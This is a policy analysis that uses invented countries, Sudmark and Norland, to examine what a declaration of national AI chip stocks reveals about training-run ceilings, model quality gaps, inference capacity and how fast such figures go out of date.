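Sudmark's planners would need to choose their assumptions before they drew a conclusion from Norland's 1.25 million H100e. With 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and 90 days, the largest possible run is 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they want a ceiling that Norland is very unlikely to beat, they should allow 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and nine months:

1,250,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.50 × 23,300,000 s ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

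Using the access total of 1.65 million H100e instead raises this to 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Sudmark could then rule out a run of 10²⁹ FLOP within nine months, if the declaration was complete and Norland added few chips in the meantime. It could not rule out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 20 times the size of Grok 4's.

The declaration would be more useful if it also gave the size of Norland's largest group of linked chips. If that group had 300,000 H100e, the generous ceiling for a run on it would fall to 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sudmark would still have to consider whether Norland could join several groups together.

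Sudmark could not tell from either line whether a run was under way. Norland could be using all its chips to answer customers' questions, or it could have set aside 200,000 for a secret military model. It could also start its largest run the day after delivering the declaration. A list of sites would not be enough either, because one site can do several kinds of work at once. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists how much power each site can draw, which may be more than it is using.

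## How well a stock predicts the quality of a country's AI

Sudmark's planners can now estimate an upper limit on the size of Norland's next training run, but they mainly want to know how good Norland's AI will be. A country's chip stock is only a rough guide to this. More chips allow more training and more experiments, which can lead to better models, and the United States ranks first and China second in both chips and model quality. But China's models are much closer to America's than its chip stock would suggest, and among smaller countries the number of chips is a poor predictor of model quality.

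### Whether the chips go into research

Suppose Norland and a neighbour, Ostland, each declare 1.25 million H100e. Norland's own developers use 500,000 of theirs for research and training. Foreign cloud companies own all of Ostland's chips and rent them to customers in other countries. At 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, Norland's developers could do this much computation in a year:

500,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.30 × 31,500,000 s ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

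If they used a tenth of it for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, they could train one model on the scale of Grok 4 each year and use the rest for experiments. Ostland's developers would train nothing, yet the two declarations would show the same total. Ostland could cancel the rental contracts in a crisis and take over the chips. It would then have to find people who had managed a large training run, and it would probably produce little of value in the first year.

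Malaysia already resembles Ostland, since Chinese developers use chips there and the resulting models count as Chinese. Norway and Japan may be examples too. *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, a Ghana Report news article that repeats older Epoch AI estimates, ranks them just behind the United States, China and the EU in computing power, but neither has produced a leading model.

France is closer to the opposite case. The United States and China received 82% of the computing capacity supplied since 2022, so France can have received only part of the remaining 18%. Yet Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same in Epoch AI's comparison as the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral's model was still well behind the best American model of the time.

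### Whether more computation makes better models

The best evidence that computation improves models came from experiments in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When developers spent the computation well, loss fell along a smooth curve:

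loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11%. The United States has about eight times as much computing capacity within its borders as China. If each country put its whole stock into one training run, the American model's loss would be about 10% lower on this curve. The formula does not predict what a 10% lower loss would enable a model to do.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a model's quality depends heavily on how the computation is used. They trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as the company's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better on nearly every test, and DeepMind didn't need a larger stock of chips to train it.

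Another change of method came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Since that release, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Reasoning models also use a lot of computation, so chips still mattered, but a count of chips would not have predicted the change of pace.

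Individual models show how loose the connection is. The table uses two editions of Epoch AI's index, whose scores differ slightly. Epoch AI calls its training figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
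| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Within weeks, DeepSeek came within about two points of Grok 3 using roughly a hundredth of the computation. General progress in methods can't explain a difference that large over so short a time. Skill probably explains part of it, and the use of other companies' models may also explain part. Moonshot, a Beijing company, later matched Grok 4 with less than a third of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

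Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a more striking example. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that its main training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4 took over three years earlier. The figure is rough because they had to guess how much text Moonshot used. The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had fallen to ninth by September.

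OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI was gaining more from additional training on tasks with graded results than from making the underlying model bigger. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled that year, so a rival who watched only the chips would have expected a larger run. However, Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more computation again.

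Experiments still require chips, so a developer with more of them can test more ideas, and at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested past improvements in training methods one by one and found that most saved only a modest amount of computation in small models. The largest gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this gain grew with the amount of computation used. The size of a country's stock may therefore also matter because a country with few chips could copy such a method but benefit less from it.

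### How quickly training methods improve

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Their estimates range from about 3 to 60 times less, largely because they measure different things.

The estimate of about threefold comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 200 measurements of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard texts. The computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Most of the data predate chatbots, and all of them predate reasoning models.

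In a later study, Epoch AI rated models on a common scale of ability, the basis of the ECI, and estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. This method captures skills that users care about, such as mathematics and programming, but it relies on outside estimates of training computation because many companies keep the actual figures secret.

In a rough analysis in late 2025, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposed treaty to halt advanced AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each level, he found the least computation that any developer had needed to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. Because he picked the model that needed the least computation at each date, his figure includes the effect of everything that makes catching up easy, such as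 copying a leader's published ideas or training on its model's answers. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which would raise the figure.

The table applies these rates to a model as capable as Grok 4, which would have taken about 160,000 H100s 90 days to train under the earlier assumptions.

| Yearly improvement | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
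| 3 times | 53,000 | 18,000 |
| 6 times | 27,000 | 4,400 |
| 16 times | 10,000 | 625 |
| 60 times | 2,700 | 44 |

The last figure is hard to take literally. A rate of 60 times a year may describe how fast others caught up over a short period, but it probably wouldn't last for two years. Even at the slowest rate, though, a stock too small to match the leaders' current models could be large enough to match those same models a year or two later.

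### Using a rival's work

A country can also benefit from computation that someone else has paid for. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Moonshot says the gains in its K3 model came from changes to the model's design.

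Distillation needs little computation. If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total 400 billion tokens, just over 1% as much text as Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. The answers are valuable because of the computation and experiments that went into the model that produced them, and most of that work was done on American chips. Sudmark would see none of that work in a declaration of Norland's stock.

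American companies can make distillation harder, and apparently have. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards had contributed to a delay in Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot's work. Moonshot has reportedly started to use answers from Google's and Meta's models instead.

Open models are an easier route. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their leading models, and anyone with enough chips can download and run them. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A country that has never trained a model can therefore use AI that is only slightly behind the best, as long as developers keep publishing their weights. Countries with plenty of chips benefit too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the American software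 company Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese one.

A government could also steal a model, since even a copy of K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to selected researchers. No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model, but one that had would probably keep it secret. It would have the finished model but not the staff who built it, and would still need chips to run it.

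### The gap in chips and the gap in models

The American lead in chips is about eightfold when chips are counted by where they are located, or fivefold if China's total includes the chips its developers rent abroad. The gap in models is easier to express as the time since the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now.

Two government bodies have tested this directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched an American model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the long ones. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses broader tests that include mathematics, science and programming. Tom's Hardware's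 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| The Decoder, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | 6 months |
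| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The results are fairly consistent, but the trend is disputed. CAISI sees the gap widening, while an index by the private research company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from this, and conclusions about hacking can't safely be drawn from other skills either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly behind the latest American models at hacking when it ranked third in the world for general ability.

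Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence for October. Percentages depend heavily on the scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only 16% apart on the ECI, although more than two years of progress separate them.

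A simple calculation connects the two gaps. If both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest run, and the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, then:

lag in years = ln(ratio of stocks) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly improvement (g) | Lag with 5 times fewer chips | Lag with 8 times fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 23 months |
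| 6 times | 11 months | 14 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 9 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 6 months |

The measured gap of four to eight months fits best with the faster rates. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because Scher's estimate is based partly on Chinese models that had caught up with American ones. But it does show that a country can have a fifth as many chips and still be only half a year behind, if it can use what the leader has learned.

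The slower rates are closer to what a country could achieve if it had to find the new methods itself. If American companies kept their methods secret and blocked all distillation, and Chinese companies stopped finding their own shortcuts, the table suggests that the same difference in chips could produce a lead of one to two years.

### What the leaders' chips explain

The strongest evidence for counting chips is where the best models come from. Every model at the top of the Epoch AI index since 2023 has been American. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train leading models, although his chart covers only models in Epoch AI's database.

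It's harder to show that chips are the reason. In support of export controls, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, training methods and electricity, which would leave chips as America's only major advantage. But the two countries' AI companies also differ in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Companies with successful models can buy more chips, so good models are partly a cause of large stocks as well as a result of them.

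Chinese developers complain about a shortage of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called it its biggest constraint, most recently in the paper accompanying its V3.2 model in December 2025. Developers have reasons to say this, since it may bring government support and makes their results look more impressive. Still, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in a leaked conversation that the company had an allocation of around 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but OpenAI's stock is probably far larger.

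Moonshot may soon provide a better test, because its staff and methods would stay much the same while its supply of chips shrank. The company trains mainly on chips it rents abroad, and the American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot lost all of that capacity, and that chips inside China couldn't make up for it. K4, its next flagship, might not appear until the middle of 2027. These are one unnamed person's predictions, and Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe.

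Even if Moonshot falls behind in 2027, the reason may be unclear, because American companies began blocking distillation more effectively at about the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the two causes apart in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Distillation mostly helps with later training, which refines an existing model, so losing it should first slow smaller updates. A chip shortage should mainly delay new flagship models that developers have to train from scratch. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term.

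### What Sudmark could infer, and for how long

A declaration would help Sudmark most if the declared stock were very small. Sudmark could be confident that a country with 10,000 H100e wouldn't set a new record in the next year or two. But that country could still download an open model and have good AI within days.

Sudmark's larger stocks should give it a lead of months rather than years. If Sudmark had five times as many chips as Norland, Norland would be 5 to 18 months behind at the rates above. The actual order could easily be different. If Norland found a training method that cut the computation needed to a fifth, it would cancel Sudmark's advantage for as long as it kept the method secret. At sixfold progress a year, the whole field makes a saving of that size in about 11 months.

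A stock is a weak predictor of the quality of a country's current AI, because developers built today's models with the chips and methods they had some months ago. It is probably most useful for predicting one to two years ahead, when chips already running will have produced new models and most current methods will have spread. Over longer periods, Sudmark would have to guess how many chips Norland would add, whether researchers would find another change as important as reasoning models, and whether American and Chinese developers would keep publishing their models' weights.

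Norland's declaration would be a better guide to the quality of its AI if it stated how much capacity the country's own developers use for research and training. In the example with Ostland, this figure would be 500,000 H100e for one country and zero for the other. Developers know how much capacity they use for this work but rarely publish it, and they can change the amount within weeks.

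## How many AI systems a national stock could run

A country needs chips to run even a model it has downloaded or stolen, so Sudmark would want to know how many copies Norland could run at once. A copy here means one stream of output for one user or one task, and hundreds of copies can share a single stored set of weights. How many copies a stock can run depends heavily on the size of the model, its speed and the generation of chip. One million H100e might run half a million copies of a very large model at high speed, or over 60 million copies of a smaller one at low speed on newer chips.

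### From prompt to answer

Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model that has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. It runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s, and each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000.

The rack first processes the prompt. It can process all 8,000 tokens together, so it fetches the weights from memory only once, which takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users there are. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user. With 100 users, it takes about 100 milliseconds, far longer than the fetch, so arithmetic limits the rack's speed at this stage.

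Writing the answer is different because each token depends on the one before it. The rack has to read the weights from memory 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. It also reads the stored results for each user at every step, which adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes less time than these reads, so memory speed determines how long the answer takes.

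Serving many users at once changes the balance, because they share each pass through the weights. Operators can also use the spare arithmetic during writing to read the next users' prompts. The time for a group of B users, in milliseconds, is then the larger of these two:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

| Users at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second for the rack |
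|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 15 s | 67 | 667,000 |

The rack can take on more users, up to about 870, without slowing the existing ones much. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed limits its total output, so each added user slows everyone down.

Real racks are slower than the theory predicts. Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. It also allowed for a common shortcut in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. With both corrections, its estimate for the rack is 400,000 tokens per second.

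Tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the MLPerf organisers published in November. With five requests at once, each received 161 tokens per second. With 1,536 at once, total output was 61 times as high, but each request received 32 tokens per second, and the slowest tenth waited over nine seconds for an answer to begin.

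### One million H100s

The number of copies follows from the total output and the speed of each copy:

copies = (tokens per second per chip × number of chips) ÷ tokens per second per copy

SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives results from July 2026 for Nvidia's B200. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion weights, one B200 produced 255 tokens per second in total when each user received 75. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic rate and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so a rough figure for the H100 is 255 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 111. For one million H100s:

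111 × 1,000,000 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.5 million copies

The table repeats this sum with SemiAnalysis' results at a higher speed and for a smaller model.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second per B200 | Copies on one million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 75 | 255 | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 100 | 117 | 0.5 million |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 100 | 685 | 3.0 million |

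Making each copy a third faster cuts the number that can run by about two thirds. The conversion probably overstates the H100's capacity, because the H100 has less memory than the B200 and cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. The conversion is least reliable at high speeds. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis's February tests, Blackwell racks have an advantage of up to about 100 times over a well-configured H100 system when each user gets very fast answers.

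How fast a chip runs a model can depend more on the number of weights used per token than on the model's total size. In the MLPerf results that Nvidia lists, a GB300 produced about 8,700 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1 and 270 with Meta's Llama 3.1. R1 is the bigger model, but like DeepSeek-V3 it uses only 37 billion weights per token, while Llama uses all of its 405 billion. The two tests also used different texts, which may account for part of the thirtyfold difference.

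The length of the text matters at least as much. Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6. The table scales the results down to 400,000 of these chips, equal to one million H100e, with each copy running at 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI considers this about the slowest speed users find acceptable.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Total output (tokens per second) | Copies |
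|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.4 billion | 67 million |
| 25,000 | 710 million | 20 million |
| 128,000 | 59 million | 1.7 million |

Prompts are typically short for ordinary questions and long for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing a program, running it and reading the error messages. If Norland's chips ran mainly agents and Sudmark used the figures for short prompts, Sudmark would overestimate the number of agents about fortyfold.

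### The same total in different chips

Artificial Analysis has built a test that directly measures how many AI agents a system can run at once, described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some with 200 steps and more than 100,000 tokens of accumulated text. Testers add agents until the system can no longer meet a target. At the slowest of three service levels, the system must deliver at least 20 tokens per second for three quarters of requests and start answering 95% of requests within ten seconds.

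Forkast reports that a rack of GB300s served 91,507 agents per megawatt at this level, about 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200. The GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts and the H200 at 700, so this comes to about 128 agents per GB300 and 3 per H200. These are upper estimates, because Artificial Analysis measured the power the chips actually drew, which is usually less than their rating.

If two countries each declare one million H100e, the one with a million H200s could run about 3 million of these agents, while the one with 400,000 GB300s could run about 51 million. The true difference is probably smaller, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup and says it may have more room for improvement.

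The number of AI systems a national stock could run also depends on equipment that no declaration of AI chips would list. Agents repeatedly reread the same text, so chips save a lot of work if the stored results from earlier steps are still available. When the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added shared flash drives to a server with eight B300s, its output per chip rose 3.7 times, according to Nexithon Technologies. Without the drives, 60% of the chips' prompt-reading was of text they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in showing a large gain, but the explanation is sound. Agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools. Quartz (2026) reports that AMD, which sells those processors, expects agent systems to need about one for every AI chip, compared with one for every four or eight in chatbot systems.

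### Copies on the chips that trained the model

Sudmark can also work out how many copies of a model Norland could run on the chips that had just trained it, without knowing the number or type of chips or the size of the model.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per token for each weight in use. Training takes about 6, because after each prediction the chips spend roughly twice as much computation again on working out how to adjust the weights. If N is the number of weights in use, D the number of training tokens and T the training time in seconds, the chips sustained this rate during training:

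6 × N × D ÷ T operations per second

If they run the finished model at the same rate, they produce:

(6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out. A model with ten times as many weights in use needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time, and those chips can then run the same number of copies. Dividing by s, the speed of each copy, gives:

copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × s)

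With 15 trillion training tokens, 90 days and 50 tokens per second per copy:

3 × 15 × 10¹² ÷ (7,776,000 × 50) ≈ 116,000 copies

| Training tokens | Training time | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 90 days | 50 | 116,000 |
| 35 trillion | 90 days | 50 | 270,000 |
| 15 trillion | 30 days | 50 | 347,000 |
| 15 trillion | 90 days | 150 | 39,000 |

The shorter run yields more copies because it needs three times as many chips.

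The formula makes two unlikely assumptions, that the chips achieve the same rate of useful arithmetic in running a model as in training it, and that all of this arithmetic goes into producing output. A copy that reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes needs nine times as much computation per token of output, which cuts the 116,000 copies to about 13,000. Slow memory could cut the number further. Running the model with 4-bit numbers after training it with 16-bit ones could raise it about fourfold on recent chips. The formula also leaves out the later training in which models practise tasks. Developers often use extra chips for this training, and those chips could run copies too.

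Even 13,000 copies would be a large workforce to gain on the day a training run ended. Chips that can train a model can also run it, but some chips can only run models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* notes that this is true of Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom. OpenAI claims 1.5 to 1.9 times the output per kilowatt of Nvidia's racks. If a country with many such chips declared only operations per second, it would look as strong in training models as in running them.

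### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index in November to rate chips for running agents. The index estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once, relative to Nvidia's GB300.

The comparison depends on a fixed task. According to a Russian technology news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request contains about 1,000 new tokens and 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the chip has already processed and stored results for. The chip therefore has to hold a very large amount of data and read it quickly, but does relatively little new arithmetic. Support for low-precision numbers also raises a chip's score.

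The index separates chips that H100e treats as alike:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Capacity for agents (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| H200 | 1.0 | about 3 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | about 25 |

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 helps isolate the effect of memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, points out that the two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the H200 produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100. The index gives the H200 a bigger advantage than that, probably because the long texts in the index need much more memory.

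Capacity also depends on how the chips are linked. By the index, a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of processor. A declaration that lists chips by type would also need to record how they are connected.

Li then applied the index to the world's stock of AI chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agents grew by a factor of 4.6, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while total 8-bit operations per second grew by a factor of 2.6. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided half of the world's operations per second but 73% of its capacity for agents. Each H100e of Blackwell provided 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as an H100e of other chips.

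American export controls keep most of those chips out of China, so its share of the world's capacity to run agents is probably below its share of operations per second. The H20's fast memory narrows the difference somewhat. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would narrow it too, since by this measure they would do as much agent work as almost 2 million H100s.

The index describes what the hardware could do and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the real output was about half what the index implied. If every chip fell short by half, comparisons between countries would still hold, but Huawei's chips probably lose more output to immature software than Nvidia's do, which would make the index overrate China. The results also depend on the task chosen, and an index built around short questions would give the GB300 a smaller lead.

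Sudmark would still learn more about Norland from a score for running agents than from H100e. Norland declares its 400,000 H100s as 400,000 H100e, and it would declare 160,000 GB300s as the same amount. On the index, the GB300s could run ten times as many agents as the H100s.

### Copies as a count of forces

The number of copies is the closest Sudmark could get to a count of forces from the declaration, since twice as many of the same chips can run twice as many copies. But it is less fixed than the number of missiles in a set of launchers that each hold one missile of a known type, because a chip's owner can decide every day which model to run on it, how fast and for how many users.

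The comparison is weaker for reasoning models, because what each copy achieves depends on how much it reasons. Such a model often does better if it writes out more intermediate steps or tries a problem several times. In OpenAI's tests, its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when it used another program to pick the best of 1,000. Giving people better answers in this way means the same chips can serve fewer of them.

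For work of this kind, the number of tasks a country can finish is more informative than the number of copies:

tasks per second = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per task

With short prompts, the 400,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier table could complete about 2.4 million answers of 1,000 tokens each second. If agents instead needed 100,000 tokens per task and worked with 128,000 tokens of text, the same chips would complete about 590 tasks a second. From the first case to the second, the number of copies falls by a factor of 40 and the number of finished tasks by a factor of 4,000.

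One user can also keep several copies busy. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second nonstop produces about 3 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day each, a third of one copy's output. Some of Apple's engineers reportedly had a daily allowance that would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, about as many as eight copies produce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A million copies could therefore serve a million officials or a much smaller number of heavy users.

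A country's existing stock can also run more copies of a given quality as models and software improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900, depending on the score. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, which don't add copies to an existing stock. If better models and software alone cut the cost of running a given level of ability to a third each year, Norland could run three times as many copies of that quality after a year without buying a chip. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent progress has come from models that cost more to use, so the number of copies of the newest models may not rise at all.

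A country can also choose between many weak copies and fewer strong ones. On the H100 figures above, Norland could run almost six copies of MiniMax M3 for each copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many weak copies are a good choice when a task splits into independent attempts and someone can easily recognise a success. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

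1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model is unable to do the task, more copies don't help.

In hacking, running more copies of a model can help against some targets, while others may require a stronger model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A government with many chips could run such searches against thousands of programs at once. The same researchers did not manage an equivalent attack on Chrome, and suggest that better instructions or a stronger model might change that. For a target like Chrome, a thousand copies of a stronger model might threaten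 Sudmark more than a million copies of GLM 5.3.

Norland and Sudmark could borrow START's counting rule for warheads. They could agree on an open model, a speed and a set of recorded tasks, then attribute a number of copies to each type of chip. Based on the Artificial Analysis results, for example, a GB300 would count as 128 copies and an H200 as 3. Both governments could test the numbers on their own hardware, and Norland would not have to reveal which models it ran. But they would need to repeat the tests often. Artificial Analysis saw people improve the software settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro almost daily after its release, so a number that was accurate when tested could soon be too low.

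## How soon a declaration goes out of date

In an invented example, Norland declares its holdings as of 31 December 2026. Sudmark receives the declaration two months later and gets no newer figure until March 2028. Norland's total will probably change in that time as it installs new chips and takes some old ones out of service. Norland will also get more work out of the chips it keeps as their software improves, so Sudmark could underestimate Norland's computing capacity even with a correct count of its chips.

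### New chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months, or growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies first bought Nvidia's H100 in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

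A declaration gives a stock, though, and Epoch AI measured sales. If sales grow by the same factor for several years, the total ever sold comes to grow by that factor too, because recent sales make up most of it. The real figures fit this well. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of December, a rise of 25%. Doubling every nine months would give 26%. If Norland's stock grows at the same pace, then:

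true stock = declared stock × 2^(months since the count ÷ 9)

| Months since the count | True stock ÷ declared stock | Declared figure is too low by | Norland's true stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.25 million |
| 2 (delivery) | 1.17 | 14% | 1.46 million |
| 6 | 1.6 | 37% | 1.98 million |
| 12 | 2.5 | 60% | 3.15 million |
| 14 (next delivery) | 2.9 | 66% | 3.67 million |

After a year, about 60% of Norland's capacity would be in chips less than a year old, none of which were in the declaration. To keep growth since the last count below 10%, Norland would have to update the figure about every five weeks:

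9 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 1.24 months

By comparison, New START's data exchanges were six months apart. Norland would also have to prepare its figures faster. If it counted every five weeks but still took two months to deliver each result, the latest figure could be 22% too low.

Published totals have gone out of date in the same way. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. That figure was already about a quarter too low when it was published, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025.

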